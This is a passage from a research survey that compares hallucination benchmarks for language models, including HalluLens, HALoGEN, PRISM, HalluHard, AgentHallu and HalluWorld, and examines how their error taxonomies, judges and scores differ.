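Out of 100 questions, Llama 3.1 405B answered about 32 correctly and 12 wrongly and refused the rest. GPT-4o answered 53 correctly and 43 wrongly. Which model ranks higher depends on how refusals are scored. On LongWiki, where neither model refused often, Wikipedia supported 71% of GPT-4o's claims and 57% of Llama's. Llama's low error rate on short questions therefore seems to be due in large part to answering only some of them.

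PreciseWikiQA in effect measures factual correctness on material that the model has probably seen, rather than consistency with the training data. Under the definition, a wrong answer would not count as a hallucination if another page in the training data supported it, but the judge compares it only with the answer from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues report that SimpleQA, a factuality benchmark with about 80% of its questions from Wikipedia, ranks models similarly. LongWiki also departs from the definition. About 5% of the models' claims could not be checked in Wikipedia, and the benchmark counts these as hallucinations even though other training data might support them.

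The invented names come closer to the definition, because no training data can describe a thing that doesn't exist. Even so, a refusal doesn't show that the model recognized the name as unfamiliar. The two Gemma 2 models declined every question about invented medicines, yet they accepted 70% to 90% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria as real. They refuse to give information on medicines in general, whether or not a particular medicine exists.

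### Searching a corpus for the error

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched large collections of text for the facts behind individual errors, rather than assuming what the training data contain. The errors came from 14 models' answers to their benchmark of 10,923 prompts in nine domains. Software breaks each answer into small units, such as an imported software package or the title of a scientific paper, and checks each one. The table includes the results for GPT-4, a 2023 model. In the last three tasks, the correct response is to refuse.

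| Task | Prompts | How the software checks | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write Python code | 1,085 | looks up packages in the Python Package Index | 4% not found |
| Summarize news | 1,278 | GPT-3.5 compares claims with the article | 3% unsupported |
| Simplify a text | 1,000 | GPT-3.5 compares claims with the text | 5% unsupported |
| Write a biography | 682 | FActScore | 13% unsupported |
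| Answer yes or no, with reasons | 1,500 | compares with the known answer | 86% wrong |
| Count and list items | 1,014 | compares with a fixed list | 63% wrong |
| Find references for a false claim | 1,780 | looks up titles in Semantic Scholar | answered 48%; 33% of titles not found |
| Describe an impossible meeting | 1,500 | Llama 2 70B judges whether the answer confirms it | answered almost none |
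| List more items than exist | 1,084 | compares with a fixed list | answered 39%; 65% of items wrong |

Some of these figures are weak evidence about hallucination in general. In samples of 100 units, the automatic checkers disagreed with human annotators on 9% of units for summaries and 8% for simplified texts, which is more than GPT-4's measured error rate on either task. In the yes-or-no task, the right answer is always "yes" for questions about prime numbers and always "no" for those about senators and flight connections, so a model's tendency to favour one answer can determine its score. RedPajama 3B, a small model that did badly on most other tasks, was wrong only 39% of the time on this one.

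Ravichander and colleagues sort errors into three types by what the training data contain:

- **Type A:** The correct fact is there, and the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** An incorrect fact is there, or a correct one that the model took out of context.
- **Type C:** Neither is there, so the model made something up by overgeneralizing.

An error can belong to both Type A and Type B in HALoGEN. For example, web text contains both accurate reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya. If a model repeated the Kenya claim, HALoGEN would count it as a hallucination and record a possible source, but HalluLens would not count it as a hallucination.

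Tracing an error requires the training data, and OLMo was the only model in these case studies with a public record of its data. Ravichander and colleagues instead searched public collections of web pages, using C4 for the Llama models and OpenWebText for the GPT models. They also needed a different rule for each kind of error.

| Error | Type A | Type B | Type C | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
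| Nonexistent code package | no rule given | the package name occurs in the corpus | no rule given | 38% to 72% of names occur |
| Impossible meeting | both people's life dates occur in documents that name them | both names occur in one document | one person's dates are missing | Type B is rare |
| Senator's wrong university | a Wikipedia article with the right one is in the corpus | sampled documents support the wrong one | the name occurs with neither | often Type A for Llama models |

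The same letter means different things in different rows. A Type A error about a senator means the model failed to recall a fact that the corpus states outright. A Type A error about a meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt only requires the corpus to contain their dates, from which the model would have to infer that Watt died before Nietzsche was born. The criterion for Type B is also loose in that row, since a list of famous Europeans could contain both names without suggesting that they met.

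The code results, which look like the clearest evidence for Type B, also include some packages that were wrongly flagged as hallucinated. When Ravichander and colleagues read some of the matching documents, they found that a "hallucinated" package could be a file inside somebody's project, an outdated package or a package listed under another name. For example, "rest_framework" is the correct name to import for a common web toolkit that the index lists as "djangorestframework". Code with that import works once the toolkit is installed, so in this case the corpus contains no incorrect fact for the model to have learned.

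The types don't suit tasks that supply a text, because a model can also misread that text. Ravichander and colleagues examined 100 hallucinated statements from the better models' summaries and found that 83% misrepresented the article, while 17% added outside information. OLMo produced 11 of the 17 additions. In a further sample of OLMo's errors, they searched ten relevant documents for each added fact and found no evidence for any of them. In simplified texts, insertions and substitutions each affected 49% of the hallucinated statements, and about 65% of the hallucinated terms that could be checked appeared somewhere in the training data.

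Finding a word in a corpus is weak evidence that the corpus caused the error. Common placeholder names such as "my_class" would turn up in any large collection of code. A useful comparison would be to search the same corpus for equally plausible package names that no model produced. If around 50% of those also appeared, the matches would mean very little. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that their search doesn't establish causes and call for studies of how including particular documents changes particular errors.

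Type A has a subtler problem, because a fact can be in the training data without the model having learned it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, shows mathematically that training produces errors even when the data contain none. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. If a senator's university appears once in the data, getting it wrong would count as Type A, "misremembered", although the model may never have learned it.

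Counting how often a fact occurs would therefore be more informative than recording only whether it is present. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) counts how often the wording of questions and answers appears in a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. In tasks where the model couldn't copy its answer from a supplied passage, questions with more common wording led to fewer hallucinations on average. This trend across many questions can't explain why a particular answer is wrong.

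### Questions built to fail in one way

Each question in *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to test one possible failure and rule out the others, so that the cause of any error is known before the model answers.

| Dimension | Intended failure | Example | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge error | the model has stored wrong or outdated information | explain the real origin of the word "gringo" | 1,933 |
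| Knowledge missing | the model has not stored the information | give the transcript of a closed UN meeting | 2,078 |
| Reasoning error | the model has the facts but combines them wrongly | decide from a news report which attacks killed more people | 2,995 |
| Instruction error | the model breaks an explicit rule | explain the calories in almonds without using commas | 2,442 |

The 9,448 items cover 65 tasks. Wu and colleagues began with 33,334 candidates from existing benchmarks, exams, news and synthetic data. Language models cleaned the candidates, looked for evidence, assigned each to one of the four dimensions and scored their quality. Eighty experts helped make the final selection.

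Like the hierarchical taxonomy of eleven types in *HAD*, PRISM counts failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, even using a comma when the prompt forbids it. It also takes 471 of its knowledge error items from TruthfulQA, the kind of material HalluLens leaves out.

The hallucination rate for a task is 100% minus the model's score, and the overall figure is the average of the four dimensions. The results cover five of the 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

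| Model | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Reasoning error | Instruction error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.80% | 6.35% | 19.68% | 15.77% | 13.90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.31% | 12.80% | 17.19% | 10.85% | 14.29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.83% | 5.57% | 24.67% | 15.35% | 15.85% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.75% | 6.24% | 29.47% | 13.13% | 17.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.15% | 18.42% | 54.02% | 32.53% | 32.03% |

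Missing knowledge appears to be the smallest problem, but the averaging understates it. Every task counts equally, and 12 of the 22 tasks in this dimension are small sets of questions about fictional things. These 12 tasks determine more than half of the score but contain only 410 of the 2,078 items. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on 11 of them, but only 74% on questions from PubMedQA, a biomedical dataset. The published prompts for this dimension also tell the model to reply "no information" when it lacks the answer, an instruction users rarely give in ordinary conversations.

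A more basic problem is that PRISM assigns a dimension to each question, while the cause of an error depends on the model. Two models can both fail the question about "gringo", one because it learned a folk tale about the word and the other because it learned nothing about it. PRISM records a knowledge error for both. The labels also go out of date. News from March to November 2025 was missing from the training data of many models in the test, but newer models may have trained on it. Wu and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out for some of the models they tested, because not every developer discloses its training cutoff.

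Some items don't fit their own dimension. One knowledge error task asks whether a word such as "thread" has the same sense in two sentences, and its instructions forbid the use of outside knowledge. The paper's example of missing knowledge is a passage that wrongly gives Paris as Albert Einstein's birthplace. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered "Paris", which is faithful to the passage, but its written reasoning mentions that he was born in Ulm, so the knowledge wasn't missing.

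### Do remedies trade one error for another?

Wu and colleagues also tested on Llama 3.1 8B whether common remedies reduce all four kinds of error. They varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, switched to the version trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned the model on a mathematical reasoning dataset. They measured reasoning errors only in mathematics.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge error | Knowledge missing | Instruction error | Mathematics |
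|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, one example | 43.15% | 11.95% | 35.28% | 94.99% |
| Base model, three examples | 43.04% | 11.79% | 35.03% | 94.81% |
| Instruction-tuned | 38.61% | 11.78% | 33.76% | 95.17% |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning | 67.02% | 29.56% | 61.87% | 89.09% |

They conclude that remedies often improve one dimension at the expense of others, but only the last row supports this. Extra examples changed almost nothing, and the supposed harm from instruction tuning is 0.18 percentage points in mathematics, or one question out of 559. Fine-tuning on reasoning solved 33 more mathematics problems but raised the other error rates by 18 to 27 points. This trade-off is real, but it comes from one small model and one narrow dataset. The fine-tuned model may have lost knowledge, or it may have started writing out solutions where the task required a short answer in a fixed format.

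Across all 24 models, however, those that rank well on one of the four dimensions tend to rank well on the others. The correlations between rankings are positive for every pair of dimensions, from 0.26 for knowledge and instruction errors to 0.68 for knowledge and reasoning errors. Developers can evidently improve several dimensions at once, even if a particular round of fine-tuning does not.

### From a wrong answer to its cause

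None of the three benchmarks identifies the cause of an individual error. HalluLens and PRISM control the test conditions, so they can show that a model fails on invented names or on questions about well-known pages. A developer can act on that result without knowing what went wrong inside the model. HALoGEN gets closer to a cause by examining specific errors and specific texts, but it shows only what information was available for a model to learn, and for most of its models it checks only a substitute corpus.

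*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) explicitly takes the more modest approach. It fixes in advance whether the requested information is available, then judges whether the response suits that condition. For example, if the prompt asks for a value that a supplied document doesn't contain, a model that invents one fails, regardless of why it did so.

To go further, researchers have to change something and see whether the error disappears. The easiest thing to change is the wording of the question. If a model repeatedly answers a rephrased question correctly, the information wasn't missing. Researchers often skip this step. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reviews papers from five major conferences and finds that 15% conclude that models need new knowledge to fix their errors. Most of these, 11% of all the papers, had not tested other prompts first. Yet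 79.2% of the researchers surveyed for the same study considered the availability of knowledge the most critical dimension for describing hallucinations.

Other researchers classify errors by what the model itself knows. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) separates cases where a model doesn't know the answer, considers it one of several possibilities, or knows it but gives a different one. The first case calls for outside information or more training, while adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers may be enough to fix the last. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to tell ignorance from errors made despite knowledge, with only moderate success. The study also found that different models make the second kind of error on different questions, even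 when they share the relevant knowledge, which a fixed label on each question, as in PRISM, can't capture.

To trace why a model got Curie's birth year wrong, a researcher could start by asking for the date in a dozen different ways. If the model usually gives 1867, it had learned the right year. If it always gives 1876, a search of the training data might turn up a page with that mistake. To show that the page caused the error, the researcher would have to retrain the model without it, which is far too expensive to do for a single error in a large model.

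## Categories for conversations, citations and agents

A single wrong answer seldom shows where the error came from. In a long conversation or a series of actions, readers can check each turn or step to look for the first one that went wrong. But errors in these longer exchanges are also harder to label, because a model may build on its own earlier mistake or cite a source that nobody supplied, and an agent can do the wrong thing without stating anything false.

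### Two ways for a citation to fail

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in three-turn conversations. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. The questions on law, research and medicine come with an instruction to cite a source for every factual claim.

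A cited claim can fail in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited work doesn't exist or its details are cited incorrectly. In a content failure, the work exists but doesn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that cites the right paper for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires answers that don't change over time, so a reader who only checked that it exists would miss the error.

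HalluHard tests source faithfulness, but unusually, the model chooses the sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't support it, even if the claim is true and another source would support it. A model that knows medicine well but remembers bibliographic details poorly would therefore do badly. Under the judge's instructions for legal cases, one wrong detail, such as a year or a page number, makes the reference fail, and the content then fails automatically. A claim that the source supports only in part also fails.

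In the published results for research questions, nearly every reference failure also counts as a content failure. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it. In the table, "thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model, research questions | No matching source | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported |
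|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Web search removed most of the reference failures for both models. The share of claims that misreport a real source halved for Opus 4.5 but hardly changed for GPT-5.2. However, many more of GPT-5.2's sources were now real, and the failure rate among those fell from about 66% to 49%. Fan and colleagues found that GPT retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link. Opus 4.5 may therefore have done better partly because it chose sources that were easier to open.

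### A judge that opens the sources

Many earlier evaluations used SAFE, a checker from 2024 that searches the web but reads only the snippets in the search results. It may therefore mark a claim as unsupported when the evidence is in the body of a paper, such as in a table. The HalluHard judge retrieves the full text instead. A language model extracts the claims that come with a citation, and the benchmark samples five per answer. For each claim, a planner runs up to five rounds of searches and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per round. Software then selects the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most, and GPT-5-mini judges the reference and the content separately. If it can't reach a verdict, the claim goes to a model that can browse the web.

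To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates label just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, which took about ten hours. On content, the judge matched their agreed labels 87.9% of the time, compared with 84.9% for an OpenAI model with web search and 81.8% for SAFE. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The judge's lead over the OpenAI model amounts to only about four claims, so its lower cost, roughly a third of the OpenAI model's, is the firmer advantage. The sample contained no claims from law or medicine.

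For programming, the judge instead checks the whole answer, because a function that looks nonexistent may be defined elsewhere in it. The judge looks for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist and for installation commands that can't work, and labels the entire answer a hallucination if it finds even one such error.

### What search and later turns change

The table gives hallucination rates by subject for the same two models, which both date from late 2025.

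| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of the configurations tested when the paper appeared in February 2026. But that average mixes two different measures, the share of bad claims in three subjects and the share of bad answers in programming. Without programming, the two models with search are 15 points apart instead of 8.

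Search did not lower the rate in every domain. Opus 4.5's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, but neither model had an improvement close to what search brought in research and medicine. Extra reasoning also had uneven effects. In law, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without thinking to 25.7% at the high setting, although it was lower at the low setting (28.8%) than at the medium one (33.5%). Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting.

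In law, research and medicine, models hallucinated more in later turns. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn came up again, depending on the model. Most did not recur, so there may be another cause. At least in law, the model playing the user is told to ask specific questions about precedents and principles, and specific questions are harder to answer correctly. The programming results fit this explanation, since the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions narrowing from "build X" to fixing one function. A researcher could separate the two causes by correcting the first answer and then asking the same follow-up questions.

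A side experiment used 350 short questions, some about research papers and artworks that don't exist and others about real but obscure ones. Models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves enough traces in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. If so, a model could do well on invented names, such as those in HalluLens, and still be unreliable on little-known real things, which users ask about far more often.

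### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a program interpreter. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 693 runs from seven agent systems, most of them built on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The tasks range from trivia and competition mathematics to long sequences of function calls. Runs average 7.6 steps, and each step records the agent's reasoning, its action and the result.

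A run counts as hallucinated if its final answer differs from the known correct answer, which is the case for 443 of the 693. For these, the annotators also marked the step responsible, defined as the earliest one whose correction would have led to the right answer:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y_gt and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y_gt }

Here τ is the run, y(τ) is its final answer, y_gt is the correct answer, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run as it would have continued if someone had corrected step t. In one example, the agent mixes up three regions, X, Y and Z, in its first step and then passes the wrong values to a Python program. The program runs properly but returns a wrong result because of the mistake in the first step.

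The formula describes an experiment, but the annotators relied on judgement. They worked with model solutions and suggested explanations written by language models, and traced each error back to its origin. They initially chose the same step in 78% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. The definition also misses any fact invented in a run that still reaches the right answer.

Liu, Yang and colleagues sorted the responsible steps into five categories with 14 subtypes, which they derived from a pilot set of 140 runs. The last two columns show how often two leading 2025 models correctly identified the responsible step.

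| Category | What goes wrong | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | the plan contains false facts, or subgoals that don't fit the task | 31.3% | 25.4% |
| Retrieval | the query is inaccurate, the retrieved text is wrong, or the summary distorts it | 26.8% | 45.1% |
| Reasoning | an inference or calculation fails | 57.6% | 64.4% |
| Human interaction | incorrect information from the user carries through the run | 39.7% | 50.7% |
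| Tool use | a call is missing, unnecessary, in conflict with another or has wrong arguments | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| All | | 32.7% | 41.1% |

The models did better at judging whether a run was hallucinated at all. GPT-5 had the best F1, 70.2 averaged over the two classes, where random guessing gives 48.5. Its accuracy was 70.6%, only moderately above the 64% that a judge would get by calling every run hallucinated. Finding the step is harder because a typical run has seven or eight candidates, and a random choice is right 8.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 41.1% of the time, but the eight open models averaged 10.9%, close to chance.

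GPT-5's result for tool use is below the 7.2% that guessing would give. Liu, Yang and colleagues suggest that judges struggle here because they must track what each call changed in the environment, whereas a reasoning error is visible in the text. GPT-5 also found the step less often in longer cases, in 23.9% of those with eleven or more steps compared with 40.3% of those with up to five.

The prompt made a large difference. When GPT-5 received the run one step at a time and had to decide after each step whether an error had occurred, it found the right step in 42.7% of cases. This is higher than the 41.1% the paper presents as the best result, but this method used more than three times as many tokens and slightly lowered the F1 for the simpler judgement.

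All of these scores come from difficult cases. Liu, Yang and colleagues had four models judge every run and removed those on which all four agreed. Those four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 13 later tested. FaithBench selected its summaries in a similar way, with a similar effect on the detectors' scores. The same judges would probably do better on an ordinary collection of agent runs.

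### Worlds with a complete answer key

*AgentHallu* needs people to decide what went wrong. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using settings in which software has a complete record of what is true. It applies the unified definition of hallucination, a claim that is false in a stated reference world, to three such settings. The gridworlds are small maps with rooms, objects, fire and floods, with 839 questions on 33 levels. The chess part has 350 questions about positions from real puzzles, which the software first advances by 14 random legal moves so that models can't rely on memorized games. The terminal part has 529 questions about the text, usually 30,000 to 60,000 characters long, that an agent saw while working on a Linux computer.

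The questions, called probes, are of five types:

- **Perception:** read off something in the current view, such as whether a door is open.
- **Memory:** keep track of earlier observations, such as the captures in a chess game when the board is no longer shown.
- **Causation:** work out causes and effects, such as which tiles will still be passable as a room floods.
- **Uncertainty:** recognize that the evidence doesn't settle the question, for example because the agent has not seen the room.
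- **Compound:** combine several pieces of evidence, such as a list of running processes and a list of files.

Chess has no uncertainty probes because the board always shows the full position. The table gives the hallucination rates of two models from 2026, both with thinking switched on.

| Probe type | GPT-5.5, grid | GPT-5.5, chess | GPT-5.5, terminal | Claude Opus 4.6, grid | Claude Opus 4.6, chess | Claude Opus 4.6, terminal |
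|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 22.7% | 9.5% |
| Memory | 5.9% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 3.8% | 2.1% | 10.2% |
| Causation | 25.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| Uncertainty | 0.1% | – | 23.1% | 3.4% | – | 39.4% |
| Compound | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Overall | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |

Liu, Gangal and colleagues conclude that the types correspond to distinct kinds of failure, but the differences between types, though large, don't carry over from one setting to another. GPT-5.5 was worst at causation in the gridworlds and nearly perfect at it in the terminal, but it did better on uncertainty in the gridworlds than in the terminal. Probes with the same name probably test largely different skills in different settings. Causation in a gridworld means predicting what will happen, but in the terminal it often means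 identifying which command produced a result already in the log. The perception probes in chess test whether a model can tell if a piece is defended or can be captured, which requires applying the rules as well as seeing the board. A developer who learned that a model was weak at "causation" would still need to know which of these tasks it had failed.

Written text misled the models even when it was true. On one gridworld level, Opus 4.6 without thinking was wrong 28.4% of the time with no notice board and 42.0% of the time with an accurate one. On another level, a sign contradicts what the agent can see. The benchmark gives priority to the agent's own observations, but even strong models partly deferred to the sign. The format of the description also affected hallucination rates. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, hallucinated on 18.8% of probes when given a list of objects and on 39.5%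 when given a map drawn in text characters.

Thinking reduced Opus 4.6's perception errors in the gridworlds from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causation errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. In chess, it cut GPT-5.5's overall rate from 48.3% to 0.3%. Such comparisons overstate the benefit of thinking, because models without it normally had only 256 tokens for their whole answer, which left little room to write out intermediate steps, while thinking models had another 16,000 to reason with.

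The labels in these worlds are certain, so nobody has to interpret an incomplete source or settle a disagreement between annotators. Researchers can also create new levels if models have trained on the old ones. But the tests ask things few users need to know, such as which tiles will flood, and they limit answers to forms that software can score, such as yes or no, a number or a position on the map. A model therefore never decides what to assert and has no occasion to invent a book or a court case, as it might in HalluHard.

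The terminal tasks are the most realistic but have the least certain labels. GPT-5.4 wrote these probes from the logs and records of file changes, and also rated whether each probe had a clear answer. This is riskiest for uncertainty probes, where the label is correct only if nothing in a very long log settles the question. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 both failed 23.1% of them. Models may be bad at admitting ignorance in this setting, as Liu, Gangal and colleagues think, but some of the shared failures could be errors in the answer key.

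### Can an action be a hallucination?

*AgentHallu* counts a missing tool call as a hallucination, although an agent that fails to make a call has stated nothing. The argument for such a broad category is that a mistake in the plan can spoil every later step of a long run, and a user who gets a wrong result needs to know where the error began. A benchmark that covered only false statements would miss some of these mistakes. An agent can also do damage without telling the user anything, for instance by changing the wrong file.

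Fan and colleagues argue that hallucination should cover only output that neither the model's knowledge nor the supplied documents support. They exclude retrieval errors and reasoning errors, such as 1 + 1 = 3, because these involve different abilities and need separate tests. *AgentHallu* uses a broader category, counting every plausible run with a wrong final answer as hallucinated. Its label is therefore nearly equivalent to "agent failure" and adds little to that existing term.

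The narrow position is hard to apply because "1 + 1 = 3" is a false statement whatever caused it. Excluding it as a reasoning error requires knowing how the model arrived at it, which is rarely clear from the text alone. HalluHard doesn't keep strictly to this exclusion. Its judge checks whether the source supports a claim, without checking whether bad reasoning produced it. In programming, the benchmark also counts calls to functions that don't exist, even though a line of code is an instruction rather than a statement.

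That case suggests a workable boundary. An instruction is neither true nor false, but it can take something for granted that is false, in this case that the function exists. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete all backups that are more than a year old:

| What the agent does | What it gets wrong about the world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| calls a deletion tool that doesn't exist | the available tools | hallucination |
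| notes that a six-month-old backup is two years old and deletes it | the age of the file | hallucination |
| deletes the old backups without testing the newer ones first | nothing | bad plan |
| receives an error message and reports that the backups are gone | the outcome | hallucination |

By this test, the false facts in plans and distorted summaries in *AgentHallu* are hallucinations, while unsuitable subgoals and missing or unnecessary tool calls are other kinds of failure. A wrong argument in a tool call is a hallucination if it names a file that doesn't exist, but not if it is merely a poor setting. When an agent relies on incorrect information from a user, the classification depends on the reference, because the agent is faithful to what it was told but wrong about the world.

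The test needs a limit, because any bad decision can be described as a false belief that the decision was good. Annotators could count only names, values and outcomes that appear in the record. Some cases would still be unclear. If the agent deletes the six-month-old backup without comment, it may have misread the date or misunderstood the request. To find out, annotators could interrupt the run, as *HalluWorld* does, and ask the agent how old the file is. They have to ask while the agent is working. Liu, Gangal and colleagues compared models that answered probes while moving through a gridworld with models that answered from a recording of the same route. Moving often reduced errors in reasoning models, by up to 13.2%, but it could increase them in tasks that relied on memory.

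## How the categories map onto one another

The schemes described so far often use different names for the same error, and sometimes the same name for different errors, so anyone comparing results across benchmarks needs to know which labels correspond. One way to find out is to apply several schemes to the same text. The invented answer about Marie Curie works well for this because its five doubtful statements are different kinds of error, if they are errors at all.

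### Five statements under six schemes

The only facts in that example's passage are Curie's birth in Warsaw in 1867 and her Nobel Prizes of 1903 and 1911. Suppose the prompt asked for a short profile based on this passage alone. The table applies each scheme's published definitions to one statement at a time. A question mark means the definitions don't determine the label.

| Scheme | Born in 1876 | Shared the 1903 prize | Wrote *A Life in Pitchblende* | Greatest scientist of her age | Hummed in the laboratory |
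|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAVABench | entity | no error | invented | subjective | unverifiable |
| HAD | contradiction with input content | baseless information | baseless information | baseless information | baseless information |
| RAGTruth | evident conflict | baseless information, evident or subtle (?) | evident baseless information | subtle baseless information | evident baseless information, perhaps true (?) |
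| FaithBench | unwanted, intrinsic | benign | unwanted, extrinsic | unwanted or benign (?) | unwanted or no label (?) |
| HalluLens | intrinsic | intrinsic or no error (?) | intrinsic or extrinsic (?) | intrinsic or no error (?) | any of these (?) |
| HALoGEN | hallucination of Type A, B or neither (?) | hallucination, but no type fits (?) | hallucination of Type A or C (?) | hallucination or not (?) | hallucination of unknown type (?) |

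The definitions determine 17 of the 30 labels. The birth year and the memoir are hallucinations under all six schemes, but each of the other three statements could be labeled as not hallucinated under at least one.

HAD's labels are clear only because the prompt restricts the model to the passage. If the prompt allowed outside knowledge, the birth year would keep its label because the passage refutes it, but the other four labels would change. The shared prize would not be an error, and the memoir would be a fabricated entity. The humming would fit HAD's definition of a fictional attribution but not its annotation criteria, which require that careful reasoning can refute the claim. The praise would have no obvious label because HAD has no type for opinions.

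In RAGTruth, evident baseless information covers fabricated details, and subtle baseless information covers inferences and opinions. The shared prize is a real fact, stated explicitly, so it fits neither description well. An annotator would also mark it "implicit_true", the label for additions that may be correct. Whether the humming gets the same label depends on how plausible the annotator finds it.

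FaithBench (Bao et al.) uses "extrinsic" only for additions that are not factual and that the passage neither supports nor implies. Nobody knows whether Curie hummed, so the label applies to that claim only if "not factual" means "not known to be true". The praise would count as benign for a reader who accepts it as a fair conclusion from two Nobel Prizes, but might count as unwanted for one who wanted only the facts.

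The definitions in HalluLens clearly label only one of the statements about Curie. Bang and colleagues define an intrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the prompt, but they also include output that the prompt merely doesn't support. The statement about the shared prize is consistent with the passage and the training data, but the passage doesn't support it. The statement about the memoir meets the definitions of both intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reads the intrinsic category broadly, counting anything the supplied text doesn't support, and uses RAGTruth to test it. On that reading, all five statements about Curie would be intrinsic.

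HALoGEN's verdicts are clearer than its types. In tasks with a supplied text, Ravichander and colleagues count every fact that the text doesn't imply as a hallucination, even a correct one. They leave subjective tasks out of the benchmark, so the praise may not count as a fact at all. The types depend on what the training data contain, and they fit the example poorly:

- The wrong birth year is Type A if the data contain the right year and Type B if they contain the wrong one. It is neither if the model simply misread the passage.
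- The data almost certainly contain the correct fact about the prize, and the model repeated it correctly, so no type of error makes sense.
- Curie did publish autobiographical notes, in 1923. The memoir is Type A if these are the correct fact to search for, and Type C if the search is for the nonexistent book.
- No correct fact about the humming is known, so there is nothing to search for under Type A.

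The statement about the shared prize shows most clearly how the schemes differ. HAD and HALoGEN count it as an error, RAGTruth counts it as an error that users can choose to exclude, FaithBench labels it benign, and FAVABench does not count it as an error. A detector that flagged only this statement would be right on some of these benchmarks and wrong on others.

### Which labels correspond

Belikova and Rykov compared the label sets of many benchmarks in October 2026 and found four recurring groups of labels. The groups include labels from the schemes already described and from FRANK (news summaries), TofuEval (dialogue summaries), FELM (chatbot answers) and DiaHalu (conversations).

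| Group | Labels |
|---|---|
| Contradictions | conflict (RAGTruth), contradictory (ANAH and FAVABench), unwanted intrinsic (FaithBench), contradiction (TofuEval) |
| Unsupported additions | baseless information (RAGTruth), unsupported (FActScore), unwanted extrinsic (FaithBench), invented and unverifiable (FAVABench), out-of-article (FRANK), extrinsic information (TofuEval) |
| Local errors | entity and relation (FAVABench), entity, predicate and circumstance (FRANK) |
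| Errors of discourse or reasoning | coreference and discourse link (FRANK), mis-referencing and reasoning error (TofuEval), reasoning (FELM), incoherence and reasoning error (DiaHalu) |

For errors of discourse or reasoning, Belikova and Rykov name only the benchmarks, not the matching labels, so the table gives the labels that seem to fit. They describe the correspondences as many-to-many, meaning that a label in one scheme can match several in another, and vice versa.

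RAGTruth's conflict label, for example, covers errors that fall into different categories in FAVABench. Curie's wrong birth year is a conflict in RAGTruth but an entity error in FAVABench. If the answer had said that Curie never won a Nobel Prize, that error would still be a conflict in RAGTruth but would probably be labeled contradictory in FAVABench.

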